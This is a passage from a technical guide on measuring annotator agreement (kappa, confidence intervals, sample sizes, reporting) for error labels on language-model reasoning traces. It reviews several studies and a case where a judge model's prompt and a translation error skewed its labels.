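Many researchers use the F1 score instead, treating one annotator's passages as the answer key for the other's. F1 ignores the unmarked text, but it does not correct for chance and compares only two people at a time. James also lists gamma, which pairs each passage from one annotator with the best match from the other, counts differences in both position and category, and corrects for chance. Klie and colleagues recommend a version of Krippendorff's alpha for passages, which they found in only one of the papers they reviewed. They suspect that few people know of it and that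 its complexity deters those who do.

Some teams need to know only whether annotators cut a trace into the same steps. Boundary edit distance counts the additions, deletions and slight shifts of boundaries needed to turn one annotator's division into the other's. Two older measures, P_k and WindowDiff, slide a window along the text and compare the annotators' boundaries inside it. Both give 0 for perfect agreement, whereas kappa gives 1. None of these boundary measures has an accepted scale for good agreement, so they are most useful for comparing two versions of the same instructions.

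### How uncertain a kappa is

The kappa of 0.445 depends heavily on a few steps. If A and B had both written "wrong" for five of the 20 steps on which they disagreed (three of A's and two of B's), kappa would have been 0.62. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The simplest formula treats chance agreement as known and calculates a standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value:

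standard error = √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / number of items) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the lopsided table, the standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) / 0.1802 = 0.118. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.21 to 0.68. A more exact formula, which also lets chance agreement vary, gives 0.24 to 0.65. For the balanced table, the simple formula gives a much narrower interval, 0.72 to 0.88, because it divides by 1 − chance agreement, which is 0.50 for that table and only 0.18 for the lopsided one.

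Both formulas assume that the 200 steps are independent, but steps from the same solution are not. Suppose the 200 steps come from 25 solutions of eight steps each, and the scheme counts inherited errors as wrong. If A sees an error in step 4 and B does not, they will probably disagree on steps 5 to 8 as well, so one difference of opinion produces five disagreements. The 20 disagreements in the table could come from four solutions.

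The usual remedy is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole problems. A program draws 25 problems at random from the 25 in the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every step and both annotators' labels for each problem drawn, then calculates kappa. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If several models answered the same problem, their solutions stay together, because a problem that is hard to judge will cause disagreements about all of them.

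Kowalska and colleagues had the same problem with dogs' eyes, because a vet who has seen one eye has a good idea of what to expect in the other. Kappa for both eyes together was 0.60, with a cluster bootstrap interval from 0.33 to 0.79.

Researchers can also make a rough correction before they have any data by multiplying the squared standard error by a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Here *m* is the number of steps per solution, and ρ measures how similar steps from the same solution are in whether the annotators agree. With eight steps and a ρ of 0.2 (an assumption that a pilot could check), the design effect is 2.4. The interval for the lopsided table then widens to between 0.09 and 0.80, which is too wide to be of much use.

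All of these intervals account only for uncertainty from the sampling of steps or problems. They do not show how much kappa would change with two different annotators, which a study with only two annotators cannot estimate.

### How many items to label twice

Rearranging the same formula gives the number of items that two annotators need to label to get an interval of a chosen width. These figures are for an interval of ±0.10.

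| Expected result | Steps, if independent | Steps, with a design effect of 2.4 | Solutions of eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the steps wrong, kappa 0.80 | 140 | 330 | 42 |
| One step in ten wrong, kappa 0.80 | 410 | 990 | 124 |
| The lopsided table, kappa 0.445 | 1,060 | 2,560 | 320 |

Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many items. Klie and colleagues suggest labelling at least 500 items twice for an expected value of 0.80 with an interval of ±0.05. The formula gives about 550 if the two labels are equally common, so their rule is reasonable in that case. The formula gives about 1,650 if one step in ten is wrong, even if the steps are independent, so 500 is too few for most step labels.

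Adding problems to the sample improves the estimate of agreement more than adding steps, since further steps from a solution already in the sample bring less new information. Labelling 124 solutions a second time would take 186 hours at the speed of Hard2Verify's annotators.

An option that requires less annotation is to include more faulty solutions than occur naturally, for example by drawing half of the sample from traces with wrong final answers. Annotators then see more errors, and the confidence interval narrows. But kappa will also rise because of the prevalence effect, so it no longer describes ordinary traces, and the team has to report how it chose the sample. This sampling also affects agreement on the label "wrong".

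### "Substantial" agreement and the 0.67 and 0.80 thresholds

Many papers describe their kappa with a word, usually one from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a guide. Other statisticians have divided the range differently. Fleiss, for example, called everything from 0.40 to 0.75 fair to good.

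The thresholds of 0.67 and 0.80 come from Krippendorff's work on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. He considered an alpha of 0.80 or more reliable, and allowed only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. Klie and colleagues note that he later called 0.80 the absolute minimum and preferred 0.90. In Artstein and Poesio's experience, datasets below these limits tended to be unreliable. This gives the thresholds some support, but there is no theoretical reason to choose 0.80 in particular.

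A fixed threshold also means different things for schemes with different numbers of categories. Suppose two annotators each choose the right category 85% of the time and otherwise pick one of the remaining categories at random. If the categories are equally common, their kappa would be 0.49 with two categories, 0.60 with three, 0.66 with five and 0.69 with ten. On Landis and Koch's scale, equally accurate annotators would have "moderate" agreement with two categories and "substantial" agreement with five. These labels make even less sense for AC1, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out, because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable. The pair who labelled at random would have "substantial" agreement, with an AC1 of 0.78.

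The interval for the lopsided table, 0.21 to 0.68, spans "fair" to "substantial", so the data don't justify calling the agreement "moderate". It would be better to set a target before the main annotation begins, based on a pilot with experts or earlier studies of similar labels, and to make it stricter if labelling mistakes would have serious consequences.

### Common mistakes in published datasets

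Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of these, 314 reported that people had labelled, written or checked the data, and 156 of those measured agreement. The review covers papers up to 2022. They came from leading conferences and journals, so the average dataset is probably documented less well.

In 52% of cases, the papers gave the agreement value without interpreting it. In another 27%, they described it in their own words, which often bore little relation to the number, and some called values below 0.3 "reasonable". Only 5% compared their result with an earlier study. About 11% of the papers that measured agreement reported only raw agreement, which would make the lopsided and balanced tables look equally good.

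Some papers used the wrong coefficient or didn't identify it. Several reported Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators without explaining how the pairwise scores were combined. Seven used correlations. Ten gave only "kappa" or "agreement", so a reader could not tell which formula produced the figure.

The most serious problem was small samples. Of the 288 agreement values, 91 were calculated on only part of the dataset, and 47 of those on 200 items or fewer. As the lopsided table shows, 200 items can be far too few to estimate kappa precisely. Yet Klie and colleagues found no confidence intervals for agreement values in any of the papers.

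The review is limited by having no agreement figure for its own categories, because one author labelled all the papers, checking them in several rounds. Judging whether a paper explained its annotation process clearly leaves more room for opinion than checking whether it contains a confidence interval.

### What to report

A report should let readers recalculate the coefficient and see which labels and annotators it applies to. A sufficient report for the lopsided table could look like this.

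| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Items and how the team chose them | 200 steps from 25 solutions, one per problem, drawn at random |
| Annotators | Two mathematics graduates, trained on 20 other solutions, who had no part in writing the codebook |
| Stage of the labels | Independent first labels, before any discussion |
| Missing labels | None; neither annotator skipped a step |
| Full counts | 170 both correct, 10 both wrong, 12 only A wrong, 8 only B wrong |
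| Coefficient, by its full name | Cohen's kappa, 0.445 (raw agreement 0.90, chance agreement 0.82) |
| Agreement on each label | 0.94 for "correct", 0.50 for "wrong" |
| Interval and method | 0.09 to 0.80, with a design effect of 2.4 for steps from the same solution |
| Target and reason | 0.70, set after a pilot; not reached |
| Individual labels | Published with the final ones |

With more than two categories, the counts form a larger table that shows which categories annotators confuse. A report of agreement on scores should also state the weights or the form of intraclass correlation used, and a report of agreement on passages should state how partial overlaps were counted.

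## How far experts agree on different kinds of label

Anyone with the answer key will mark 45 as the wrong answer to the pens problem, but two annotators can still disagree about whether step 3 is a "wrong operation" or a "misread problem". People may agree far more on whether an answer is right than on what is wrong with the reasoning, but testing this requires the same people to judge both in the same texts. Few studies do this, but there is one in research mathematics and another in medical calculation.

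### The same graders, two kinds of label

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 77 research-level mathematics problems that require a proof. The mathematician who wrote each problem grades the models' answers to it without knowing which model wrote which. The grader gives a progress score from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete solution), then answers "true", "false" or "not sure" to eight statements about errors and achievements.

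To check reliability, several people independently graded answers to 18 of the problems, which gave 144 comparisons between two graders.

| Statement about the answer | Kind | Graders agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The final result is right | Achievement | 93.7% |
| The model understood the problem | Achievement | 81.5% |
| The answer is useful | Achievement | 75.9% |
| The answer shows insight | Achievement | 68.9% |
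| Some facts or sources are hallucinated | Error | 74.4% |
| The model misunderstood a concept | Error | 74.0% |
| There is a mistake in a calculation | Error | 70.4% |
| The logic is incorrect | Error | 66.7% |

On the progress score, the graders matched exactly in 56.2% of comparisons and came within one point in 89.6%. Kappa was 0.40, which is consistent with these figures if it is unweighted. Linear weights would raise it to roughly 0.5 if the graders used the four scores about equally often.

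The gap between 93.7% and 66.7% is unlikely to come from how common each label was, even though the eight percentages are not corrected for chance. With two labels and 66.7% agreement, kappa cannot exceed 0.40, however common the errors are. For 93.7% agreement to give a kappa that low, about 94% of the answers would need the same label for the end result (assuming the graders were equally strict). The models' results were more mixed than that. GPT-5.4, the best of them, completely solved an estimated 49% of the problems.

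Part of the gap arose because the regraders knew the problems less well than the people who had written them. Schmitt and colleagues found that regraders sometimes marked a solution as incorrect because they did not know that a theorem cited by the model existed and applied. This lowers agreement on logic and hallucinated facts. It affects agreement on the end result much less, because the grading page shows a sample solution next to the model's answer.

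The graders also lacked a full codebook. The grading page has a short tooltip for each category and lets graders note their own rules, such as "Matrix errors count as Calculation, Theory errors as Logic". Another grader could reasonably put a matrix error under logic. This may partly explain the low agreement on calculation errors, even though such errors are largely objective.

The percentages leave out every comparison in which either grader chose "not sure" or "not applicable", and the paper doesn't give the number left out for each statement. The 144 comparisons are also far from independent, because there are eight per problem on average.

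The gap was smaller in medicine. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studied calculations that doctors make from a patient's notes, such as estimates of kidney function. Two medical experts and some non-experts judged models' answers to 46 questions, separately checking the formula, the values taken from the notes, the arithmetic and the final answer.

| Agreement between | Formula | Values | Arithmetic | Final answer |
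|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 84.8% | 84.8% | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| An expert and a non-expert | 72.3% | 78.1% | 66.6% | 91.3% |

Across 46 questions, the experts disagreed on two final answers and seven formulas, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap is much wider when one of the two annotators is a non-expert, as it was in *IMProofBench* when some graders knew less than others. Wang and colleagues report only raw agreement, and we can't tell from a single pair of experts how much other pairs would differ.

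### Naming the error

Other studies measured agreement on error categories alone. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a command line. Its scheme has 17 error codes, including "reasoning error", "repetitive cycles" and "budget exhaustion". Two annotators separately labelled 60 runs that the system had recorded as failures, and the team kept 42 for the analysis. Each of the 42 runs has a yes or no for each code, which makes 714 decisions.

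The annotators made the same decision 86.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.472 (95% interval 0.393 to 0.554). Most decisions were "no", and kappa falls when one label is rare. The published figures imply that both annotators marked an error in about 57 decisions and only one did in about 94, so both marked 38% of the errors that at least one of them marked.

Even 0.472 may overstate how well the annotators agreed, because Zhou and colleagues pooled the decisions for all 17 codes before correcting for chance. Two people who ticked only "reasoning error" for every run, without reading any of them, would get a pooled kappa of 1. Annotators can therefore score above zero just by knowing which codes are common. Calculating a separate kappa for each code would remove this effect, but 42 runs are too few to estimate it for most of the 17.

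Of the 18 excluded runs, six had been marked as failures although their answers were correct or equivalent to the correct one, and in nine others the team could not settle the outcome. The verdict on the final answer was therefore wrong or uncertain in a quarter of the sample. Final answers are easy to label only when the question is clear and the reference answer is reliable.

*From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026) reports a higher kappa, 0.72, for a scheme with nine error types. Four models, now long out of date, explained 60 articles of Vietnamese law in plain language and gave an example of each. Each model did this twice, producing 480 explanations. Two law students from a team of five independently labelled each explanation, and the kappa measures their agreement before the students settled their disagreements in a group session led by the researcher.

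Some of the nine types look easy to confuse. An explanation of inheritance law that leaves out an exception could be an "omission of exceptions" or an "oversimplification", which the scheme defines as losing critical legal nuance. The students found 594 errors in the 480 explanations, so some explanations must have had more than one, but Le doesn't explain how the kappa calculation accounts for several labels or changing pairs of students. One type, the failure to follow a cross-reference, never appears in the final labels. If the calculation counted both students leaving that box empty as agreement, the unused type would have raised the kappa. Le also acknowledges that students may miss subtle errors that a practising lawyer would notice, and when both students miss the same error, their labels still agree.

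The same students scored the explanations for legal accuracy from 1 to 5. The paper doesn't report how far they agreed on those scores, so we can't directly compare that with their agreement on the error types. Claude 3 Opus had the highest accuracy score but also the most errors, so the two kinds of label rank the models differently.

*PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers errors in understanding implied meaning. One test question asks what Mary means when she says of her new town, "This town is a chimney." The right answer is that the town is dirty. A model that answers that all the houses have chimneys has both taken the words literally and failed to interpret a metaphor. The scheme has a category for each error, and annotators can tick both. Three people labelled 40 wrong answers using five such categories, without knowing which model had written each answer. They agreed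 on 83.8% of the yes-or-no decisions about whether a category applied, with an average kappa of 0.628.

Two of the three annotators belonged to the project, and the third was an outsider. If the scheme had depended on unwritten knowledge, the outsider should have agreed less with the other two than they did with each other. There is no sign of this, since the outsider's kappas with the two insiders were 0.551 and 0.707, and the insiders' kappa with each other was 0.625. But the study had only 40 errors, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

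### Physicians and proposed labels

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the medical studies, labelled each step only as right or wrong. Language models planted errors in correct medical reasoning, for example by inventing a test result or removing a check for allergies. Physicians then reviewed the results. In one part of the study, two physicians from a pool of 86 independently reviewed each of 1,000 altered traces, with 5,763 steps in total. They agreed on 84.7% of the steps, and kappa was 0.691. The interval for kappa, calculated by resampling whole traces, was 0.669 to 0.713, which is narrow because the sample is large. Kappa was measured before any second physician checked the labels.

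Both physicians saw the same proposed labels and could accept or correct them, which probably raised their agreement. They still disagreed on about 880 steps. Natural errors may also be harder to judge than planted ones, which the models inserted by following a recipe for each error type. The scheme has 14 error types, but the researchers did not publish agreement on them, so the result doesn't show whether physicians agree less on the type of an error than on its presence.

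*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.61 between two graduate students in clinical medicine who independently sorted 500 medical traces into three types of failure. The researchers deliberately added borderline cases that their automatic classifier was unsure about, so agreement on ordinary traces would probably be higher.

*FormalRx* (2026) deals with errors in translating mathematics into a language that a computer can check. Annotators reviewed a model's work in four tasks, and two people judged 38 samples from each. Kappa was lowest (0.684) for judging errors that the model had inserted and highest (0.895) for judging the error categories it had assigned. The second result may be a counterexample to the idea that error categories are hard to agree on, but deciding whether a proposed category is acceptable is easier than choosing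 one from a list, because two people can accept the same proposal even if they would have chosen different categories.

Those two kappas are also odd, because each equals twice the raw agreement (84.2% and 94.7%) minus 1. Cohen's kappa has that value only if at least one annotator uses the two labels equally often. The researchers may have had balanced samples, or may have reported the prevalence-adjusted kappa under the wrong name.

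### Why the kappas can't be ranked

In this table, percentages are raw agreement and the other figures are kappas. "Judge model" includes automatic classifiers.

| Study | Field | Item | Labels | Annotators | Agreement between people | Before discussion? | Judge model and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmitt and colleagues | Research mathematics | Whole answer | Score from 0 to 3 | Mathematicians, some less familiar with the problem | 0.40 | Yes | – |
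| Schmitt and colleagues | Research mathematics | Whole answer | 8 statements, true or false | The same | 66.7% to 93.7% | Yes | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Medical calculation | Stage of a calculation | Right or wrong | 2 medical experts | 84.8% to 95.7% | Yes | 78.3% to 97.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Agents' reasoning tasks | Whole run | 17 codes, yes or no | 2 people | 0.472 | Yes | 0.538 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Agents' reasoning tasks | Step | 6 functions | 3 people | 0.470 | Yes | 0.644 |
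| Le | Vietnamese law | Whole explanation | 9 error types | 2 of 5 law students | 0.72 | Yes | – |
| Park and colleagues | Implied meaning | Wrong answer | 5 overlapping types | 3 people, 2 from the project | 0.628 | Yes | 0.614 |
| *MedPRMBench* | Medicine | Step | Right or wrong | 2 of 86 physicians | 0.691 | Yes, but with proposed labels | – |
| *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* | Medicine | Whole trace | 3 kinds of failure | 2 graduate students | 0.61 | Yes | 71% to 94% |
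| *FormalRx* | Formal mathematics | A model's output | Acceptable or not | 2 people per sample | 0.684 to 0.895 | Not stated | – |

The table doesn't show that law students agree better about legal errors than mathematicians do about proofs, because a difference in how common errors are can be enough to reverse the order of two studies. The physicians had slightly lower raw agreement than AlphaDiana's annotators (84.7% against 86.8%) but a much higher kappa (0.691 against 0.472). The physicians' figures imply that they labelled about half of the steps as wrong, whereas AlphaDiana's annotators answered "yes" in only about 15% of decisions. If errors had been that rare in the medical traces, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.39, lower than AlphaDiana's.

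The number of categories also affects measured agreement, because a mathematician choosing between four scores has more ways to disagree than a physician choosing between right and wrong. The method for combining several labels affects it too. AlphaDiana and PragReST pooled yes-or-no decisions, while Le's method is unknown.

The samples also differ in difficulty. Park and colleagues used only wrong answers, AlphaDiana used only failed runs, and the physicians saw planted errors. The 500 medical traces included extra borderline cases, which would lower agreement even if the categories were good.

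Finally, agreement may depend on whether the annotators helped to write the scheme. In the second AlphaDiana row, three people labelled what each of 60 steps does, such as planning, reasoning or verification. Their average kappa was 0.470, far below the alpha of 0.89 that ReasoningFlow's annotators reached on a similar task with a scheme they had helped to write. Authorship may explain some of that difference, but the categories and traces were different too. The AlphaDiana result also shows that agreement can be low even when the labels do not depend on whether a step is correct.

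The comparisons within a single study are therefore the best evidence for the original claim. They support a limited version of it, that when there is a reliable reference answer, experts agree more on whether the final answer is right than they do about the reasoning. The gap was 27 percentage points for incorrect logic in research mathematics, where unequal knowledge widened it, and 7 to 11 points for the two medical experts. Questions without an answer key, such as those in philosophy, don't have this easier label.

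Neither study distinguishes cases where one annotator missed an error from cases where both saw it but chose different categories. In a better test, trained experts would all label the same traces for whether the final answer is correct, whether there is any error, where the first error occurs and what category it belongs to. Publishing the counts for all four labels would show where agreement falls.

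### Judge models and people

A judge model can agree with human annotators more than they agree with each other, so its agreement with them does not measure how reliable their labels are. In AlphaDiana, the judge model's kappa with the two annotators averaged 0.538, compared with 0.472 between the annotators. But the model made the same decision as one annotator 91.5% of the time and as the other only 84.5% of the time, which is less often than the two annotators agreed with each other (86.8%). The model's labelling was therefore close to one annotator's, and the figures don't show which annotator was right.

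Agreement with human annotators also depends on the model, and newer models don't necessarily agree more. Park and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to create and apply their categories, and its average kappa with the three annotators was 0.614, compared with 0.586 for GPT-4.1 and 0.548 for GPT-5.5. GPT-4.1-mini may have had an advantage because it had proposed the categories. Its 0.614 was also calculated from decisions pooled across categories, and the average of its kappas for the separate categories was 0.497.

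In the medical calculations, the judge model agreed with the experts on formulas more often than the experts agreed with each other (90.2% against 84.8%), but less often on the values taken from the notes (78.3% against 84.8%). A single average would not show that the model was a weaker substitute for a second expert when checking those values.

Comparing a model with a majority vote can make it look better still. For AlphaDiana's step functions, the judge model agreed with the human majority on 90.9% of the steps, while two people agreed with each other on only 63.2%. The 90.9% figure excludes the five steps with no majority, and a majority vote also cancels out some individual mistakes. When the model was compared with one person at a time, as in the human comparison, it agreed on 76.0% of the steps.

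## Finding the causes of disagreement and revising the scheme

A low kappa shows that annotators disagree but not why, and the right remedy depends on the cause. If two annotators chose different categories because the codebook has no rule for the case, the designer should add one. If one of them misread the step, a new rule would only make the codebook longer. Someone therefore has to reread the disputed traces to find the cause of each disagreement.

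### Listing the disagreements

With two annotators, the designer can start by counting how often each pair of categories was given to the same item. In this invented example, A and B each chose one category for each of 100 faulty steps.

| | B: wrong operation | B: misread problem | B: calculation error | B: wrong quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong operation | 24 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| A: misread problem | 3 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
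| A: calculation error | 1 | 0 | 27 | 2 |
| A: wrong quantity | 1 | 1 | 2 | 15 |

Annotators A and B agree on 75 of the 100 steps, and kappa is 0.66. Fourteen of the 25 disagreements are between "wrong operation" and "misread problem", so the designer should look at the boundary between those labels first. In 11 of the 14, A chose "wrong operation" and B chose "misread problem". Random slips would probably be more evenly divided, so A and B seem to be following different rules. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotator disagreement, also separates systematic from random variation, because a model can learn only the systematic kind.

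Merging the two categories would raise agreement to 89 steps and kappa to 0.82, but it makes sense only if a developer would fix both errors in the same way.

A list of disagreements leaves out the mistakes that annotators share. In *Repair or Resample*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three people independently label 536 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The annotators recorded which of four kinds of failure applied, which was the main one, and where the failure began. All three gave identical answers for 210 runs, but a fourth annotator, who reviewed every run, changed 23 of those. The fourth annotator could also be wrong, but 11% is too many to assume that unanimous labels are correct.

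*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reports a check of 46 records where models had contradicted the human labels. Most were real model errors, but many were annotators' mistakes. The researchers did not check the records where models and annotators agreed, so they could only speculate that mistakes there were rare. A designer should therefore add a random sample of agreed items to the list.

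### Six causes and their remedies

*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) describes three established sources of disagreement: ambiguous text, unclear guidelines and differences between annotators. Revising a scheme requires dividing these sources further, because each one includes problems that need different remedies.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | An annotator reads "36 + 5 = 41" as "36 + 5 = 42" and marks a calculation error | Correct the final label and leave the scheme alone |
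| Unclear rule | "The shop gets 4 more, so 41 + 4 = 45." The codebook covers a misreading and an addition in separate sentences, but not in one step | Rewrite the rule and add the case as an example |
| Overlapping categories | "41 + 4 = 46", in a codebook with no rule for two mistakes in one step | Merge the categories, allow several labels, or say which has priority |
| Defective item | The question has lost the words "gives away 4 pens", but the answer key still says 37 | Repair or remove the item |
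| Missing knowledge | Only one annotator knows that a program should call `logging.shutdown()` just before it closes | Provide a reference, or assign someone who knows the subject |
| Real ambiguity | "With 4 gone from 41, 45 are left." The model may have added, or it may have subtracted wrongly | Keep both labels |

It makes sense to check the question, the answer key and the trace first, because changing a rule cannot fix a defective item. Each annotator can then label the item again without seeing the other's label, which corrects most slips. If they still disagree, they should point to the sentence in the codebook that they relied on. If they read the same sentence differently, that indicates an unclear rule. If they relied on different sentences and both fit, that indicates overlapping categories. If one annotator relied on a fact that the other did not know, the cause is missing knowledge.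 Ambiguity should be the last explanation considered, and accepted only when each annotator finds the other's reading reasonable. Otherwise, disagreements caused by gaps in the codebook can be dismissed as ambiguity.

Annotators' written reasons make this sorting much easier. Jacovi and colleagues used the reasons in REVEAL to study its disputed steps. Of 52 disputed logic steps, 42% involved a calculation or a unit, 31% an unclear reference or standard of comparison, and 29% an invalid inference in an earlier step. A step could have more than one cause. Of 199 disputed factual steps, 26% required general knowledge or an inference beyond the source, and 24% depended on how the labels were defined. They think that clearer instructions and annotators who knew the subject, such as sport or science, would have prevented some of these disputes. But they had already revised the task over three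 pilot rounds, so clearer instructions can be hard to write.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares asking raters to choose one option with asking them to select every option they consider reasonable, which matters when categories overlap. Suppose two annotators both think that "wrong operation" and "misread problem" fit a step. They would disagree half the time if each picked one at random, but they would agree if each selected both.

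Allowing several labels does not help if one of the categories is unclear. Luan and colleagues' annotators could select any of the four kinds of failure that applied. Fleiss' kappa was between 0.69 and 0.72 for three of them, but only 0.37 for "repeated or stalled progress". Annotators had difficulty deciding when a second attempt becomes a repetition. The fourth annotator also added this category in 86 cases where none of the first three had chosen it. Under Luan and colleagues' rule, an attempt counts as repetition only after the trace has shown that the current plan cannot work, and one justified retry is not enough. They report only one round of independent labels, so we can't tell how much the rule helps. "Repeated or stalled progress" already combined two categories from an earlier scheme, so merging categories doesn't guarantee agreement either.

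Splitting a category can help when annotators agree on most of it but not on one part. If they agree that a false sum is a "calculation error" but disagree about whether careless rounding is one, a separate category for rounding would confine the disagreement to those cases.

Judge models may miss many defective items. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, studied questions about images that a small model had answered correctly and a larger model from the same family had not. Three people labelled 127 of these questions, and a majority judged 15.7% to be badly annotated or ambiguous. The judge models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave that label to 2.6% and 10.5% of the questions they labelled. These rates are not directly comparable, because the people saw a selected sample and GPT-5.4 labelled all 1,300 questions, but they are a reason to have people check the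 items.

### A category that depended on the order of tests

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, found several of these causes in one project. The project began as a study of how often a model notices a required part of a problem and then drops or misapplies it, an error Beesetty named "compositional collapse". Twelve models attempted 22 school mathematics problems, which were variations on eight basic ones, in a total of 11 languages. After technical failures, 2,316 answers remained, of which 1,546 were wrong.

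A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every answer and quoted any evidence of three kinds of error: collapse, "drift" (a correct start followed by an error that spreads), and broken formatting. A program then gave each wrong answer a single category. It tested for collapse first and stopped at the first match. Wrong answers with no evidence of any of the three went into a leftover category.

Many errors fit both main categories, collapse and drift. Suppose an output contains this reasoning: "The shop gives away 4 pens. 36 + 5 = 41. 41 + 4 = 45. So 45 are left." This fits collapse because the output mentions the gift but then adds the 4 pens instead of subtracting them. It also fits drift because the reasoning starts correctly and a later error carries over into the answer.

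The judge model quoted evidence for more than one category in 775 of the 1,546 wrong answers (50.1%), and 761 of those combined collapse and drift. Collapse was the most common category for all 12 models when it was tested first. When Beesetty moved drift ahead of collapse, drift became the most common for 11 of them. Across the six possible test orders, the share of failures labelled as collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, and the share labelled as drift from 14.9% to 64.7%.

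The figure for collapse is highest when the program tests for collapse first, which counts every answer with any evidence of it, and lowest when the program tests for it last, which counts only the answers with no evidence of anything else. A paper could therefore report both figures and leave out the order. Beesetty recommends rerunning the classification with the order changed and reporting how often categories occur together, neither of which requires new labels. The overlap was smaller among the better models, but it was still 38.7% for the eight that solved at least a tenth of the problems.

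### Comparing the judge model with people

Beesetty also had native speakers of all 11 languages review 179 of the answers, with one reviewer for each language. The reviewers saw the question, the correct answer and the model's output, but not the judge model's verdict or the name of the category. They first said whether the answer was right and, if it was wrong, whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

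In 97.8% of cases, the reviewers and the judge model agreed on whether the answer was right (kappa = 0.932). They disagreed on four answers, all involving text that had been cut short. In two of these, Beesetty's preparation of the documents had removed the final answer from the reviewer's copy.

The reviewers considered 142 answers wrong. On those, kappa for collapse was just 0.093.

| | Reviewer: collapse | Reviewer: not collapse |
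|---|---|---|
| Judge model: collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Judge model: not collapse | 14 | 34 |

The annotators agreed on 72 of the 142 answers (50.7%). Random labelling at their usual rates would have produced 45.7% agreement. The prevalence effect can't explain this result, because raw agreement was low too. PABAK and AC1 were both below 0.02.

The collapse category may be too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or people may be able to apply it consistently while the judge model applied it differently. To find out, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 answers without seeing the first reviewer's labels. The second reviewers marked 21 answers as unclear. On the other 121, the two sets of reviewers agreed with a kappa of 0.659 (95% interval 0.514 to 0.785), so people can apply the category with reasonable consistency. Leaving out the unclear answers may have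 inflated kappa, which is 0.650 if they all count as "not collapse" and 0.467 if they all count as collapse.

Beesetty then replaced Claude Sonnet 5's original prompt with the reviewers' instructions. This time the model also marked some answers as unclear, which left 106 answers that everyone had labelled yes or no.

| Labels for collapse compared | Answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First and second reviewers | 121 | 0.659 |
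| Original prompt and first reviewer | 121 | 0.074 |
| Original prompt and second reviewer | 121 | 0.094 |
| Original prompt and second reviewer | 106 | 0.147 |
| Reviewers' instructions and second reviewer | 106 | 0.636 |
| Reviewers' instructions and first reviewer | 106 | 0.537 |
| Original prompt and reviewers' instructions | 106 | 0.197 |

The same model's labels matched people's far better than they matched its own under another prompt, so most of the gap came from the instructions. The original prompt defined collapse more broadly, as a part of the problem that the model being assessed "noticed or invented" and then dropped. It also asked for evidence of every kind of error, which may encourage a model to find errors, and told the labelling model to judge against the answer key. The reviewers had one yes-or-no question and an example. Beesetty changed all of this at once, so the experiment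 doesn't show which difference mattered most.

Comparing Claude with a second judge model would not have revealed the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using the original prompt, agreed better with Claude (0.333) than with either set of reviewers (0.064 and 0.090). Anyone who compared only the two models might have concluded that the category was somewhat unreliable and missed that much of the fault lay in the prompt both models used.

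### A clause missing from two translations

The judge model found collapse in 94 of the 142 wrong answers, 1.81 times as many as the first reviewers, who found it in 52. Beesetty broke the figures down by language and by group of problems, and found that much of the difference came from two similar problems about spotted puppies. Without those two problems, the ratio was 1.17.

In the English version of one of these problems, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots". Of the 900 puppies, 702 are his and 99 of the others are spotted, so the percentage of spotted puppies is 801/900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations say only "13 puppies", so a reader has no reason to count Ibrahim's puppies as spotted and will get 99/900, or 11%.

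None of the 12 models got either problem right in Bengali or Chinese. People also reviewed 32 of the Bengali and Chinese answers to these problems. The judge model found collapse in 27 of them, while the two sets of reviewers found it in 4 and 8. One reviewer wrote that the model had treated Ibrahim's puppies as unspotted because the question did not mention spots. The models had solved the problem they were given, and the judge model had mistaken a translation error for a reasoning failure.

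Beesetty had already compared the numbers in each translation with those in the others. This check found a Chinese translation in which "eight vacant apartments in each of five complexes" had become "every apartment is vacant", which changes the number of vacant apartments from 40 to 500. It couldn't find the error in the puppy problem because the number 13 was still there.

The missing clause explains part of the difference in how often the judge model and the reviewers found collapse, but very little of their disagreement about where it occurred. When Beesetty excluded the puppy problems in every language, kappa rose only from 0.093 to 0.180. The missing clause also can't explain all of the difference on the puppy problems, since the judge model found collapse more often than the reviewers in the 25 answers to intact translations too (76% against 28%). But 21 of those answers were in Telugu,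 for which Beesetty was the first reviewer.

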